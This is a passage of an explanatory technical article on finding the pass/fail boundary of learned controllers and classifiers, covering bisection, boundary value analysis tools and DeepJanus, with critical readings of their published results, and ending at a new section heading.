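# Mapping the boundary between passing and failing behavior of learned controllers

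## What the pass/fail boundary of a controller is and how one point on it is found

A learned controller is a policy, usually a neural network, that has been trained to choose actions from observations. Such controllers steer cars, fly drones and move robot arms. Each succeeds in some situations and fails in others, and a tester who wants to know where to trust one can look for several things. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists three for tests that treat a system as a black box: disturbances that make the system fail, the most likely failure, and the probability of failure. A tester can also look for the pass/fail boundary, which is the place where success turns into failure.

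### The terms in one example

A car is travelling at 7 m/s (about 25 km/h) when an obstacle appears in its lane. A neural network receives the camera images and operates the brake. The tester runs this scenario in a simulator as a closed-loop test, which means that the controller's actions change what it observes next. Braking slows the car, so the obstacle grows more slowly in later images. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) contrasts this with open-loop testing, which practitioners use mainly for single components, e.g., to measure the accuracy of perception. An open-loop test can show that the network detects the obstacle in a stored image, but testing whether the car stops in time requires a closed loop.

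A scenario is one concrete test situation, given by parameter values. This example needs only one parameter, the gap between the front bumper and the obstacle at the moment the obstacle appears. The scenario space is the set of all scenarios that the chosen parameters can describe. Here it is a line, and adding speed as a second parameter would make it a plane. The choice of parameters limits which failures a search can find. If the network cannot detect obstacles in low sun, for example, no search will reveal this in a space that has no parameter for the sun.

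A stated rule gives each run a verdict of pass or fail. In the braking example, the car fails if it touches the obstacle. Many search methods also need to know how close a run came to the other verdict, so they use a margin, a signed score that is positive when the controller passes and negative when it fails. For the braking car, the margin can be the gap minus the distance the car takes to stop. If the simulator lets the car roll on through the obstacle, a margin of −0.4 m means that the car needed another 40 cm of road. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* describes two common ways to score a run. One is miss distance, such as the closest approach between two aircraft. The other is temporal logic robustness, which applies when the safety requirement is written as a formula about events over time and measures how close the run came to violating that formula.

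The pass/fail boundary, which some authors call the frontier, consists of the places in the scenario space where the verdict changes. Each run returns the verdict for only one scenario, so nobody can observe the boundary directly. The practical evidence for it is a boundary pair, which is two scenarios closer together than a set distance, one that the controller passes and one that it fails. A failure region is a connected set of scenarios that the controller fails. A single failure is one failing scenario that a tester reports without information about the scenarios around it. It may be in the middle of a large failure region or it may be isolated, and a reader cannot tell which from the report alone.

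### Bisection by hand

Suppose the car passes with a gap of 10 m and fails with a gap of 2 m. The result changes somewhere between the two, and we can narrow down where in the fewest runs by testing the midpoint, keeping the half whose ends have different results, and repeating. The car fails at 6 m, so a change lies between 6 m and 10 m. It passes at 8 m, which narrows the range to between 6 m and 8 m. The eight runs for a car that needs a gap of 7.3 m are as follows.

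| Run | Gap (m) | Verdict | Remaining bracket (m) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | fail | 6 to 10 | 4 m |
| 2 | 8 | pass | 6 to 8 | 2 m |
| 3 | 7 | fail | 7 to 8 | 1 m |
| 4 | 7.5 | pass | 7 to 7.5 | 50 cm |
| 5 | 7.25 | fail | 7.25 to 7.5 | 25 cm |
| 6 | 7.375 | pass | 7.25 to 7.375 | 12.5 cm |
| 7 | 7.3125 | pass | 7.25 to 7.3125 | 6.3 cm |
| 8 | 7.28125 | fail | 7.28125 to 7.3125 | 3.1 cm |

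The ends of the last bracket form a boundary pair about 3 cm apart. A bracket of width *w* shrinks to *w*/2ⁿ after *n* runs, so the eight runs above shrink 8 m to 8 m/256. An evenly spaced grid this fine would take 255 runs between the two starting points. Five more bisection runs would narrow the bracket to less than a millimetre.

The margin can speed this up. If the car always needs 7.3 m to stop, its margin is −1.3 m at a gap of 6 m and +0.7 m at 8 m. A straight line through the results of these two runs crosses zero at 7.3 m. But a controller that brakes harder for nearer obstacles has no fixed stopping distance, so its margin follows a curve and the straight-line estimate has to be checked with further runs.

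Bisection on the verdict assumes nothing about the shape of that curve, but it makes three other assumptions, each of which learned controllers can violate.

This search varies only one parameter, so the result of 7.3 m applies only at 7 m/s and with the road surface, light and obstacle used in the simulator. If speed also varies, the boundary is a curve in the plane of gap and speed. Adding a third parameter makes it a surface. Bisection still works along any straight line between a passing scenario and a failing one, but it finds only one boundary point per line, and someone has to decide which lines justify the simulator runs.

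The search also relies on each verdict being repeatable. If the car passes nineteen times in twenty at 8 m but happens to fail on run 2, the bracket becomes 8 m to 10 m. Every later run then passes, and the search ends with a boundary pair at 8.00 m and 8.03 m, about 70 cm from the right place. It can't correct the error because it never returns to a half that it has discarded.

Finally, bisection assumes that the verdict changes only once between the starting points. Suppose the car also fails at gaps from 8.6 m to 8.9 m, because at that distance the obstacle blends into a road marking. None of the runs in the table falls in that range. The boundary pair at 7.3 m is still correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the car handles every gap from there up to 10 m. Bisection guarantees only that the verdict changes somewhere inside the final bracket, not that the line divides into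 one safe part and one unsafe part.

### Which failures count

Is a boundary at 7.3 m good or bad? That depends on the validity domain, the set of scenarios that the controller has to handle. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, compute a safe following distance for highway traffic from a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.2 s. For a stationary obstacle, and without the 5 m of clearance that they add, their formula reduces to

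*d* = *v*²/(2 · 5) + 0.2 · *v*

At 7 m/s this gives 4.9 m of braking plus 1.4 m of reaction, or 6.3 m in total. A car with those brakes and that reaction time hits the obstacle at any smaller gap, whatever its controller has learned. Unlike the failure at 2 m that started the bisection, the failures between 6.3 m and 7.3 m are evidence against the controller, because a better one would have stopped in time.

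Humeniuk and colleagues count a collision as a valid failure if the other car began its maneuver from the safe distance and the controller under test still crashed into it. They discard collisions in which the other car cut in too close or braked when it was already too close. Without such a filter, a search rewarded for every collision will tend to produce invalid ones, because ramming a car is easier than exposing a weakness in its controller.

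The same reasoning applies beyond braking. Riccio and Tonella (2020) point out in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* that a trained network returns an output for any list of numbers, whether or not the input makes sense for its task. Far enough from the intended inputs, it will fail somewhere. The existence of a failure region is therefore nearly trivial, and they judge a network's quality by the part of that region that overlaps the validity domain.

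Whether a failure counts as valid therefore depends heavily on how someone draws the domain. Humeniuk and colleagues chose a reaction time of 0.2 s. An earlier tool assumed zero, which would lower the limit in the example to 4.9 m. A generous 0.5 s would raise it to 8.4 m, and the same controller, with its boundary still at 7.3 m, would have no valid failure at all. The boundary is measured, but the domain is partly a decision about what to demand of the controller, so a result that reports only their overlap doesn't show which of the two changed.

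### The same idea in ordinary software

Programmers have tested at boundaries for decades. A program treats whole groups of inputs alike, and developers make mistakes, such as off-by-one errors, where one group ends and the next begins. Boundary value analysis therefore tests inputs at these boundaries. If a ticket price changes at the age of 18, the tester tries 17 and 18. Glenford Myers described the technique informally in 1979, and White and Cohen gave a more formal version, called domain testing, in 1980. Evidence for the value of boundary value analysis is mixed. *Automated black-box boundary value detection* (2023) reports that early work found random testing at least as effective, while later studies found clear benefits from testing boundary values.

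The technique long remained manual, because no objective method existed for finding the boundaries in the first place; Myers himself doubted that anyone could write a cookbook for it. Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, proposed a measure that a computer can search with. They took the derivative from calculus, the change in a function's value divided by the change in its argument, and replaced both subtractions with distances that work for any kind of data. For a program *P* and two inputs *a* and *b*:

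program derivative = distance between *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) / distance between *a* and *b*

(Strictly, they use the name only when *b* is the nearest neighbor of *a*, and call the general ratio a difference quotient.) A high value means that two nearby inputs give very different outputs, as one expects of inputs on opposite sides of a boundary.

For example, a function that converts a number of bytes into readable text returns "99.9 kB" for 99,949 and "100.0 kB" for 99,950. If the output distance is the difference in text length, the outputs and the inputs are each 1 apart, so the derivative is 1. Moving the second input to 99,951 lowers the derivative to 0.5 because the inputs are now 2 apart. For 99,951 and 99,952 it is 0 because both outputs are "100.0 kB". These values depend on the choice of output distance. By text length, the step from 999.9 MB to 1.0 GB is larger than the step from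 9 to 10 bytes, but a distance that compares characters reverses that order. The difference in text length is also 0 between 37.9 GB and 38.0 GB, so that step goes undetected.

*Automated black-box boundary value detection* introduced AutoBVA, a tool that combines this measure with a search. It draws a random starting input and explores around it in one of two ways. The simpler one changes each argument by one in both directions and records any change in the output. The other, boundary crossing search, first finds a bracket around the boundary and then bisects it. For example, starting from 13 February 2022, it lowers the day to 12, 10, 6 and −2, doubling the step each time until the program returns an error. It then repeatedly halves the interval between 6 and −2 until it reaches day 0 and day 1. AutoBVA sorts the pairs by whether both outputs are valid, one is an error or both are, groups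 similar pairs, and shows the tester a few from each group.

With 30 seconds per function, it found candidate pairs for about 76% of 259 public functions in the core library of the Julia programming language, and for about 70% of 354 internal ones. One of the boundaries revealed a mismatch between the language's documentation and its behavior. However, any two neighboring inputs whose outputs differed in length counted as a candidate in these experiments, and a person had to judge whether the difference mattered.

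A search that rewards only a high derivative also tends to return to the same few steep places. *SETBVE* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an archive, a grid in which each cell stands for one combination of properties of a pair, such as the length of the inputs and the number of errors among the two outputs. Each cell keeps only the best pair found for it. The search looks for pairs to fill empty cells as well as better pairs for full ones, and an optional last step looks for more pairs close to those already in the archive, to trace a boundary along its length. On 30 functions with integer inputs, SETBVE covered up to 90 percentage points more of the archive than the baseline, AutoBVA, which typically stopped improving after 30 seconds. This measure favors SETBVE, since it counts the cells that SETBVE is designed to fill. Still, the result shows that a set of excellent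 boundary pairs can miss most kinds of boundary.

### What a learned controller changes

The program derivative applies to controllers in a simple form if the verdict is used as the output. The output distance is 1 when two verdicts differ and 0 when they agree. The derivative of a boundary pair is then one divided by the distance between its scenarios, so it rises as the scenarios move closer together. The bisection above raised it from 1/8 per metre to 32 per metre. The margin is a less reliable choice of output here. For the car that always needs 7.3 m, the margin grows by one metre for every metre of gap, so the derivative is 1 everywhere and does not identify the boundary. It would identify a sudden drop in the margin, e.g., at a gap where the network fails to detect the obstacle and the margin falls by several metres.

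A deeper difference is in the specification. A calendar fixes where valid dates end, so the tester of a date function can compare the program's boundary with the calendar's. For the car, the specification supplies the rule for the verdict (no contact with the obstacle) and perhaps a validity domain, but no document gives 7.3 m as the distance at which the behavior should change, and no line of code contains that number. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) had already extended the technique to programs whose specification is incomplete or missing, which is the normal case for a learned controller. The search is therefore meant to find where the boundary lies after training, rather than to check that it is in the right place. The tester of a network also cannot rely on the traditional assumption that one input represents its whole group, because no written condition defines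 the groups.

This may partly explain why roboticists have hardly used the technique under its own name. In *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026) compared 247 papers on robot testing with the standard methods of software testing. They found none that reported boundary value analysis, even after searching by hand for methods their database query had missed. Related work exists under other names, including frontier search. Chur and colleagues also describe two obstacles to any such work. Robots operate in environments so varied that testers struggle to specify the expected behavior, and sensor noise and variation in the motors can make the same test give different results on different runs.

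Closed-loop tests also take longer to run than tests of simple functions, because they have to simulate physics and camera images for the whole episode. AutoBVA's simpler search collected an average of more than 6,000 candidate pairs in 30 seconds for a function that computes body mass index. Riccio and Tonella ran their search for 4,000 generations with 100 pairs of handwritten digits, but for only 100 generations with 12 pairs of simulated roads. According to *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), the repeated runs needed to measure a boundary currently take too much computation in simulators that produce realistic images with neural rendering.

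Locating one boundary point for the braking car takes eight runs. Repeating each run ten times to guard against a stray verdict brings the total to 80, and doing this at twenty different speeds takes 1,600 runs. At a minute per run, that is more than a day of simulation for a single curve, with the road surface and light held fixed. A tester can reduce the number of runs by fitting a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little compute, to past runs. The model predicts the verdicts of new runs, so the simulator runs only where the prediction is in doubt.

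## DeepJanus: pairs of near-identical roads and digits that split success from failure

Bisection finds one boundary point on a chosen line. For a lane-keeping car there is no obvious line to choose, because the shape of a road depends on many numbers. DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella published in 2020, searches the space of road shapes for many boundary pairs in one run, favoring pairs that differ from one another. Each pair consists of two similar roads, and the car stays in its lane on only one of them.

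DeepJanus is meant to help manufacturers meet a requirement in ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for assisted and autonomous driving, to identify unsafe situations and show that these situations are sufficiently implausible. An engineer can check whether anyone would build the boundary roads it finds.

Riccio and Tonella also applied DeepJanus to a network that recognises handwritten digits. This network is not a controller, since its output has no effect on the next image it receives. But testing it takes far less computation than simulating a drive, and most of the later work on DeepJanus's weaknesses also uses image classifiers.

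### Roads and digits as movable points

DeepJanus edits an input model, a compact description that a program can turn into the image or simulated scene. The model of a road is a smooth curve through a series of control points. In the experiments, a starting road has ten control points. The first is in a fixed position, and each of the others is 25 m from the one before. A road must fit inside a square of fixed size and not cross itself. Everything else stays constant, with flat asphalt, two lanes, grass on both sides and a clear day.

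For digits, a tracing program converts a 28-by-28-pixel image into Bézier curves. Each curve has a start point, an end point and two control points that shape it. The search moves one of these points, and a renderer turns the curves back into pixels. The strokes stay smooth, so the search can produce odd handwriting but no speckled noise.

The road model has no parameter for fog or worn lane markings, so the search cannot find failures they cause. It also leaves out the state of the car on the road, which a later tool, GenBo, varies.

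### Scoring a pair

DeepJanus is an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a population of candidates, changes them at random and retains the better ones. Each candidate is a pair of inputs. To create a pair, DeepJanus copies a seed, which is an input that the network handles correctly, and changes one of the two copies.

Two fitness functions score the pair. One of them, *f*₂, measures how close the pair is to the boundary, and it needs a margin for each input. For the car, the margin is half the width of the lane minus the distance between the car and the centre of the lane, taken at the worst moment of the drive. For a digit, it is the network's confidence in the correct answer minus its highest confidence in any other answer. The search tries to minimise

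*f*₂ = margin of A · margin of B, if this product is positive; otherwise −1

Suppose the lane is 4 m wide, so the largest possible margin is 2 m. A pair of roads might develop as follows (the margins are invented).

| Step | Margin on road A (m) | Margin on road B (m) | Product | *f*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the seed, change B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Tighten a bend in B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
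| Tighten the same bend in A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Tighten the bend in B again | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.03 | −1 |

In the last row, the centre of the car strays 10 cm outside its lane on road B but stays inside on road A. The pair straddles the boundary, so it gets the best possible score, −1. The score would be the same if the car strayed 1.5 m outside the lane on road B, so the search isn't rewarded for finding larger failures. If the car fails on both roads, the product of the margins is positive again. For example, margins of −0.2 m and −0.1 m give 0.02, so the search can move a pair back to the boundary after both roads have entered the failure region.

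The other fitness function, *f*₁, is meant to keep the pairs different from each other and the two members of each pair similar. The search maximises

*f*₁ = sparseness − *k* · distance between A and B

Sparseness is the distance from a pair to the nearest pair in an archive of boundary pairs found so far. For digits, distance is the Euclidean distance between the pixels of two images. For roads, it is a weighted edit distance, the total weight of the edits needed to turn one road's sequence of points and angles into the other's.

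Riccio and Tonella set *k* to 0.01 for roads, so if roads A and B are 12 apart and the nearest archived pair is 50 away, *f*₁ is 50 − 0.01 · 12 = 49.88. Bringing the two roads closer by 5 would add only 0.05, while moving the pair 5 further from the archive would add 5. Since *f*₁ rewards almost only novelty, the similarity within a pair must come mainly from the changes being small and from a rule for admission to the archive.

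### From seeds to an archive

In each generation, the search uses NSGA-II, a standard method for problems with more than one objective, to select parents. One pair dominates another if it is at least as good on both fitness functions and better on at least one. The pair above, with an *f*₁ of 49.88 and an *f*₂ of −1, dominates a pair with 30 and 0.06. It doesn't dominate a pair with 60 and 0.54, which is further from the boundary but more novel. NSGA-II gives the highest rank to pairs that no other pair dominates. Among pairs of equal rank, it selects those whose scores have few close neighbours first.

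DeepJanus then mutates a copy of each selected pair by moving one point in one of the two roads. If the new road breaks a constraint, or is identical to its parent or its partner, the tool tries again. It then simulates a drive on the new road and recalculates the scores.

DeepJanus considers every pair that straddles the boundary for its archive. It adds the pair if the distance to the nearest archived pair is above a threshold, which is 35 for roads and 4 for digits. Otherwise, it keeps whichever of the two pairs has the more similar members. The pair in the example enters the archive because its distance of 50 is above 35. A later pair at a distance of 20 from it, whose two roads are only 7 apart, would replace it.

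Finally, DeepJanus replaces a few of the most dominated pairs with new ones, at most 2 of the 12 for roads. It makes these from seeds that have not yet produced an archived pair, if any are left. This repopulation step helps the search leave an area where it has stopped improving.

DeepJanus outputs the archive as it stands after the last generation. The archive's size depends on the threshold, so the number of pairs is not a count of separate weaknesses. The algorithm also sets no maximum distance between the two inputs in a pair. If the search finds only one pair in a part of the space, no other pair can replace it, so it stays in the archive even if its two roads differ a good deal. A tester who needs pairs within a set distance has to filter the archive afterwards.

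The search also requires a lot of computation for a closed-loop test. Each of the 100 generations has 12 newly changed roads, so one run needs at least 1,200 simulated drives. DeepJanus has no surrogate model to reduce that number.

### A good and a poor version of each network

If the pairs are informative, they should differ between good and poor networks, so Riccio and Tonella trained a good and a poor version of each network. The good digit classifier recognised 99.1% of the standard test images. The poor one had the same design and training data but a learning rate a thousand times lower, and it recognised 84.3%.

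The lane-keeping network received camera images from BeamNG, a driving simulator with detailed physics, and returned a steering angle. It learned by imitating the simulator's autopilot. The poor version learned from a single road shaped like a sine wave, and the good version learned from that road and 30 varied ones. Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus ten times on each of the four networks, using new seeds for every run.

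To find out which boundary digits were valid, the researchers took 90 misclassified images per classifier, nine for each digit, and showed them to 20 crowdworkers, with one person judging each image. An image counted as valid if that person recognised the digit from which the search had started. By this measure, 69 of 90 images (77%) from the good classifier were valid, compared with 82 of 90 (91%) from the poor one. The good classifier mostly failed on digits that people also found difficult. On a scale from −2 to 2, people's average confidence was 0.46 for its valid images and 1.52 for those from the poor classifier.

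The validity test for roads was an American highway guideline that recommends a curve radius of at least 47 feet (14.3 m) at 15 mph, the speed of the simulated car. Only 1 of 142 boundary roads for the good car met the guideline, by a margin of 11 cm, compared with 56 of 229 for the poor car.

This is the study's strongest result, because the difference is large and the guideline existed before the experiment. However, the share of valid roads among the boundary pairs depends on where the search went and how finely the archive divides the space, so it is not the probability that the car fails on a valid road. Three quarters of the poor car's boundary roads were also too tight, partly because DeepJanus does not enforce the minimum radius while it searches. If it did, every simulated drive would use a valid road. For the good car, the archive might then be almost empty, and the tester would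 have to decide whether failures were absent or just hard to find.

In a separate survey, Riccio and Tonella showed people one boundary input from each version, side by side, with two people judging each comparison. In 77% of the digit comparisons, both found the image from the poor network easier to recognise, and in 4% both chose the one from the good network. For roads, both thought the poor car's road was easier to drive in 79% of cases and the good car's in 9%. In the remaining cases they disagreed. So an engineer could probably tell which of two such networks is better by looking at a few boundary inputs.

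### What the radius measures

Riccio and Tonella proposed the radius as a single-number summary of the boundary. It is the average distance between the boundary inputs and a simple reference input that any version of the network should handle. The reference is a straight road or, for digits, the same digit in a computer font that resembles handwriting. The inner radius uses the passing member of each pair, and the outer radius uses the failing one. A larger radius should mean that the network tolerates larger departures from the reference.

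| Radius | Good version | Poor version | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, inner | 10.58 | 10.28 | 2.8% | 0.0003 |
| Digits, outer | 10.60 | 10.33 | 2.6% | 0.0006 |
| Roads, inner | 55.97 | 52.85 | 5.9% | 0.018 |
| Roads, outer | 57.24 | 55.57 | 3.0% | 0.093 |

All four differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. The difference in outer radius for roads also misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05, although Riccio and Tonella describe the road radius as significantly larger for the good version without making an exception for the outer radius. For the inner radius, the printed *p* of 0.018 may be an error that understates the significance, since the published means and standard deviations, with ten runs per version, give about 0.002. This experiment can't reliably distinguish the two cars by outer radius, but ten runs are too few to show that the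 radius is the same for both.

The comparison was also easy. A test accuracy of 84% already identifies the poor classifier, and a boundary search isn't needed to distinguish a car trained on one road from a car trained on many. Two versions per task cannot show whether the radius rises steadily with quality or whether it could separate two controllers that score equally on ordinary tests. Separating such controllers would be more useful, because ordinary tests can't do it.

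Part of the difference in radius could also come from the seeds. Each version started from inputs that it already handled correctly. The good car can stay in its lane on more winding roads, so its seeds may have been further from a straight road before the search changed anything. This would still reflect a real difference between the cars, but a much simpler test on random roads would also find it.

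The radius also depends on the distance measure. Riccio and Tonella tried other reference inputs and reached the same conclusions, but they took their distance measures from earlier studies and did not vary them. An edit distance between roads has no direct meaning for a driver. A difference of 3 could be one sharper bend or many slight shifts along the whole road, and these are unlikely to be equally hard for the car.

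### DLFuzz as a baseline

Riccio and Tonella compared DeepJanus with *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), a tool that changes pixels directly. DLFuzz uses the network's gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to make the original answer less likely and the next few answers more likely. A second term in its objective rewards activating selected neurons, which is meant to exercise more of the network's logic. DLFuzz repeats small changes until the network gives a different answer.

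DLFuzz needs no human labels to detect errors. The image looks the same before and after DLFuzz alters it, so if the network gives two different answers, at least one is wrong. Guo and colleagues checked all 366 images generated in their experiments and found none in which the object's identity had changed. Unlike DeepJanus, DLFuzz needs access to the network's internals.

DLFuzz, run on the two digit classifiers with the same seeds as DeepJanus, gave an outer radius of 9.89 for the good classifier and 9.98 for the poor one. The difference is not significant (*p* = 0.385), and the good classifier should have had the larger radius. DLFuzz could not be compared directly with DeepJanus on driving because it alters single stored images and cannot run a closed-loop test.

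Riccio and Tonella conclude that DeepJanus explores the boundary more thoroughly because its radius is larger. But a larger radius is also supposed to indicate a better network. On the good classifier, the two tools' radii differ by 7%, more than twice the 2.6% difference that DeepJanus finds between the good and poor classifiers. The radius therefore depends on both the network and the search, so it can be used to compare networks only if the tool and its settings stay the same.

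A smaller radius could also mean that DLFuzz found a closer part of the boundary. A seed and its DLFuzz image are also a boundary pair, and a very close one if distance is measured in pixels. That pair matters more to a tester worried about attackers, who can change individual pixels, than to one worried about bad handwriting, which produces changes more like those of DeepJanus.

The DLFuzz figures also help explain why the radii differ so little. DLFuzz's images stay close to their seeds, so its radius of nearly 10 is roughly the distance between ordinary handwriting and the computer font. Most of DeepJanus's radius of 10.6 was therefore probably present before the search changed any digits. The distance from each boundary input to its seed would be a more sensitive measure of how much an input can change before the network misclassifies it.

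### Who decides what is valid

The case for DeepJanus over DLFuzz also rests on realism, which Riccio and Tonella judged by looking at the images. In a later study, they measured a related but different property, and DeepJanus's advantage largely disappeared.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared five tools using judgments from 220 crowdworkers. They separated two questions that the first study had combined: whether an image is valid and whether it preserves its label. An image is valid if a person can assign it to any class in the domain, and it preserves its label if that class is the one the search started from. If the search changes a 5 into a clear 6, the image is valid but doesn't preserve its label, so a network that classifies it as a 6 is correct. Two people judged each image, and the study discarded images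 if they disagreed about validity.

People judged all the handwritten digit images from both tools to be valid, and 93% of those from DeepJanus and 99% of those from DLFuzz preserved the label. By this measure, DLFuzz's pixel changes are at least as good as DeepJanus's changes. The study treats realism and validity as separate properties because an image with slight noise can look artificial and still be easy to read. DLFuzz scores high because an image that hardly changes keeps its label, but such an image also adds little as a new test case.

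The results were different for photographs of house numbers from Google Street View, where the curve model reduces a colour photograph to a black-and-white outline. The two judges agreed on 76 of 100 DeepJanus images and considered 46 of them valid. Only 9% of the valid images, about four, still showed the original digit, so almost none of the failures that DeepJanus reported on this data set were evidence against the classifier. For DLFuzz, 96% of the images were valid and half of these preserved the label. DeepJanus thus depends on a good input model. Riccio and Tonella found no effective model for more complex photographs and left the tool out of that part of the comparison.

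The study also tested two programs that assess validity automatically. Each uses a network trained to reconstruct the training images, and rejects any image that the network reconstructs badly. On handwritten digits, one program accepted 97% of the DeepJanus images but only 37% of the DLFuzz images, all of which people could read. On house numbers, it accepted none of the DeepJanus images. A tester who relied on this program alone would have misjudged DLFuzz on the digits and DeepJanus on the house numbers, even though the two programs agreed with people 78% of the time on average.

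Even with human judges, the numbers depend on the procedure. Judges passed 77% of the digits from the good classifier in the 2020 experiment and 93% in the 2022 study. The 2020 figure covers all ten digits, with one judge per image, while the 2022 figure covers only the digit 5, uses a different classifier, and leaves out disputed images. Neither figure alone shows how much of the result is due to DeepJanus. For roads, anyone who applies the highway guideline gets the same answer, but the guideline covers only the tightness of the bends, so a road can meet it and still be one that no engineer would design.

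### Aiming at the boundary between two classes

DeepJanus starts from a digit and accepts any misclassification. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) introduced Mimicry, which targets a chosen boundary, such as the one between 5 and 6. Mimicry also replaces the hand-made input model with StyleGAN, a generative network that learns from the training data to produce images of each class.

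StyleGAN represents an image as a stack of layers of numbers. The early layers control the overall shape, the middle ones texture and finer structure, and the last ones mostly colour. Mimicry generates an image of the starting class and asks the classifier for its second most likely answer, which becomes the target. It then generates an image of the target class and blends the two stacks, with a separate weight for each layer. An evolutionary search adjusts these weights to minimise

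|confidence in start − confidence in target| / (confidence in start + confidence in target)

If the classifier gives 90% to 5 and 8% to 6, the difference divided by the sum is 0.82/0.98, or about 0.84. With 48% and 44%, it is about 0.04. A second objective favours new combinations of weights. The target can change during the search if another class turns out to be closer.

Weißl and colleagues tested Mimicry on five image data sets of increasing difficulty, with up to 15,000 classifier predictions per boundary image. DeepJanus could run on three of them. They checked whether each search had stayed on the intended boundary by counting the results where the starting class was no longer among the classifier's two most likely classes. On house numbers, this happened for 28% of the DeepJanus images and 1% of the Mimicry images. People also recognised a valid class more often in Mimicry's images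 than in DeepJanus's, at 97% against 83% for handwritten digits and 87% against 79% for house numbers.

The journal version by Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) reports that Mimicry comes up to 25 times closer to the boundary than the baselines. The distance here is the gap between the classifier's output confidences and an even split, which is almost exactly what Mimicry optimises. DeepJanus stops rewarding progress toward the boundary as soon as a pair straddles it, and it compares the two members of a pair as inputs, not by the classifier's output. The comparison shows that Mimicry achieves its own objective, but it doesn't show that the two inputs in a DeepJanus pair are far apart.

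Unlike DeepJanus, which returns a boundary pair, Mimicry returns a single image for which the classifier's output is balanced between two classes. People may find that image ambiguous too. For handwritten digits, judges saw the original digit in 46% of Mimicry's images, compared with 69% for DeepJanus. This ambiguity is not a defect when locating the boundary, since an image halfway between 5 and 6 should look like either. It matters when counting failures, because a classifier that labels such an image a 6 may be right.

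More complex images make this worse. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, judges recognised the original class in only 19% of Mimicry's images. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) tested Mimicry on ImageNet again in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, as a baseline for a new tool, HyNeA. Judges recognised the original class in 29% of Mimicry's images and 79% of HyNeA's. That comparison used 20 respondents and replaced Mimicry's objectives with HyNeA's, so it is partly a test of a modified tool.

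HyNeA uses gradients to steer an image generator toward a chosen wrong answer while penalising changes to the image. It needed about 25 classifier evaluations per ImageNet image, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry. However, it needs gradients from the classifier, so it can't treat the classifier as a black box.

None of these tools transfers directly to a controller. Mimicry targets the second most likely class, which a steering network doesn't have because it outputs an angle. HyNeA would need gradients through the whole simulated drive. For lane keeping, the tools therefore don't fix the weaknesses of the road experiment.

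### Verdicts that depend on the run and the simulator

Another weakness of the road experiment is that the same simulated drive may end differently when repeated, a problem image classifiers mostly avoid. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its simulated driving tests had inconsistent outcomes, depending on how it defined a failure. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes for a small mobile robot with a neural controller, including the physics engine, rounding in calculations, variations in the neural network's response time and communication delays between components.

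A variation of a few centimetres doesn't change the verdict on a road where the margin is 1 m, but it can on a boundary road. Inconsistent verdicts are therefore likely to be more common among boundary roads than among ordinary test roads. DeepJanus doesn't repeat drives to confirm a verdict before it archives a pair. As with bisection, the search never corrects a stray verdict, so two roads on which the car almost always passes can enter the archive as a boundary pair and stay there. The search also selects for the pairs in which this is most likely to happen. A tester can guard against this by driving each road in the archived pairs again, say ten times. For the 142 pairs of the good car, this would take 2,840 drives, a modest addition to the 12,000 or more that the ten searches needed.

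Repeating a test doesn't help if the boundary depends on the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) ran the same lane-keeping network on the same road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. A road that DeepJanus places just beyond the boundary in BeamNG may therefore be well inside it in another simulator. The 2020 experiments didn't check this with a second simulator.

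## Boundary states inside an episode: backtracking search and GenBo

DeepJanus changes the road before each drive and records one pass or fail result for the whole drive. But the car passes through hundreds of states, each with its own position, speed and heading, and it may come close to failing in some of them even if it completes the drive. A tester can therefore also keep the scenario fixed and look for a boundary between states within an episode (one complete run). Two research groups have done this, but they define the boundary differently.

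### The last state with a way out

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) defines a bad state as one from which every policy is certain to reach an unsafe state, such as a collision. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action from it can lead directly to a bad state. Neither definition refers to the controller under test.

The braking car from the earlier example cannot stop in less than 6.3 m at 7 m/s. If its controller chooses every 0.1 s between waiting and braking to a stop, each wait brings the car 0.7 m closer to the obstacle. With 6.5 m left, the car can still stop if it brakes now. If it waits once more, only 5.8 m are left and it will hit the obstacle whatever the controller does. So 5.8 m is a bad state and 6.5 m is a boundary state. With 7.2 m left, waiting leads only to 6.5 m, where the car can still stop, so 7.2 m is not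 a boundary state.

Tappler and colleagues find boundary states with a depth-first search, which follows one course of action to its end before it tries another. The search attempts the task without the controller. Suppose it starts 10 m from the obstacle and in each state tries waiting first, then braking. Its first attempt ends in a collision. It goes back one state and tries braking there, which also ends in a collision, and it keeps going back until it reaches 6.5 m, where braking works. The run that completes the task is the reference trace. The boundary states are the states on this trace where the search switched to another action after the first one failed, in this case only 6.5 m.

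The result depends on the order in which the search tries actions. If it tried braking first, the car would stop at the first attempt, and the search would end without backtracking or recording a boundary state. The search therefore returns a sample of the boundary states along one route.

In a game or simulator with random outcomes, the search has to repeat each action. To observe an outcome of probability *p* at least once with confidence *c*, it needs

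repetitions = log(1 − *c*) / log(1 − *p*)

For an outcome that occurs one time in ten and a confidence of 90%, this gives 22 repetitions. But this confidence applies to each outcome separately. If ten states each have one such outcome, the chance of observing all ten is only about 35%.

### From backtracking points to tests

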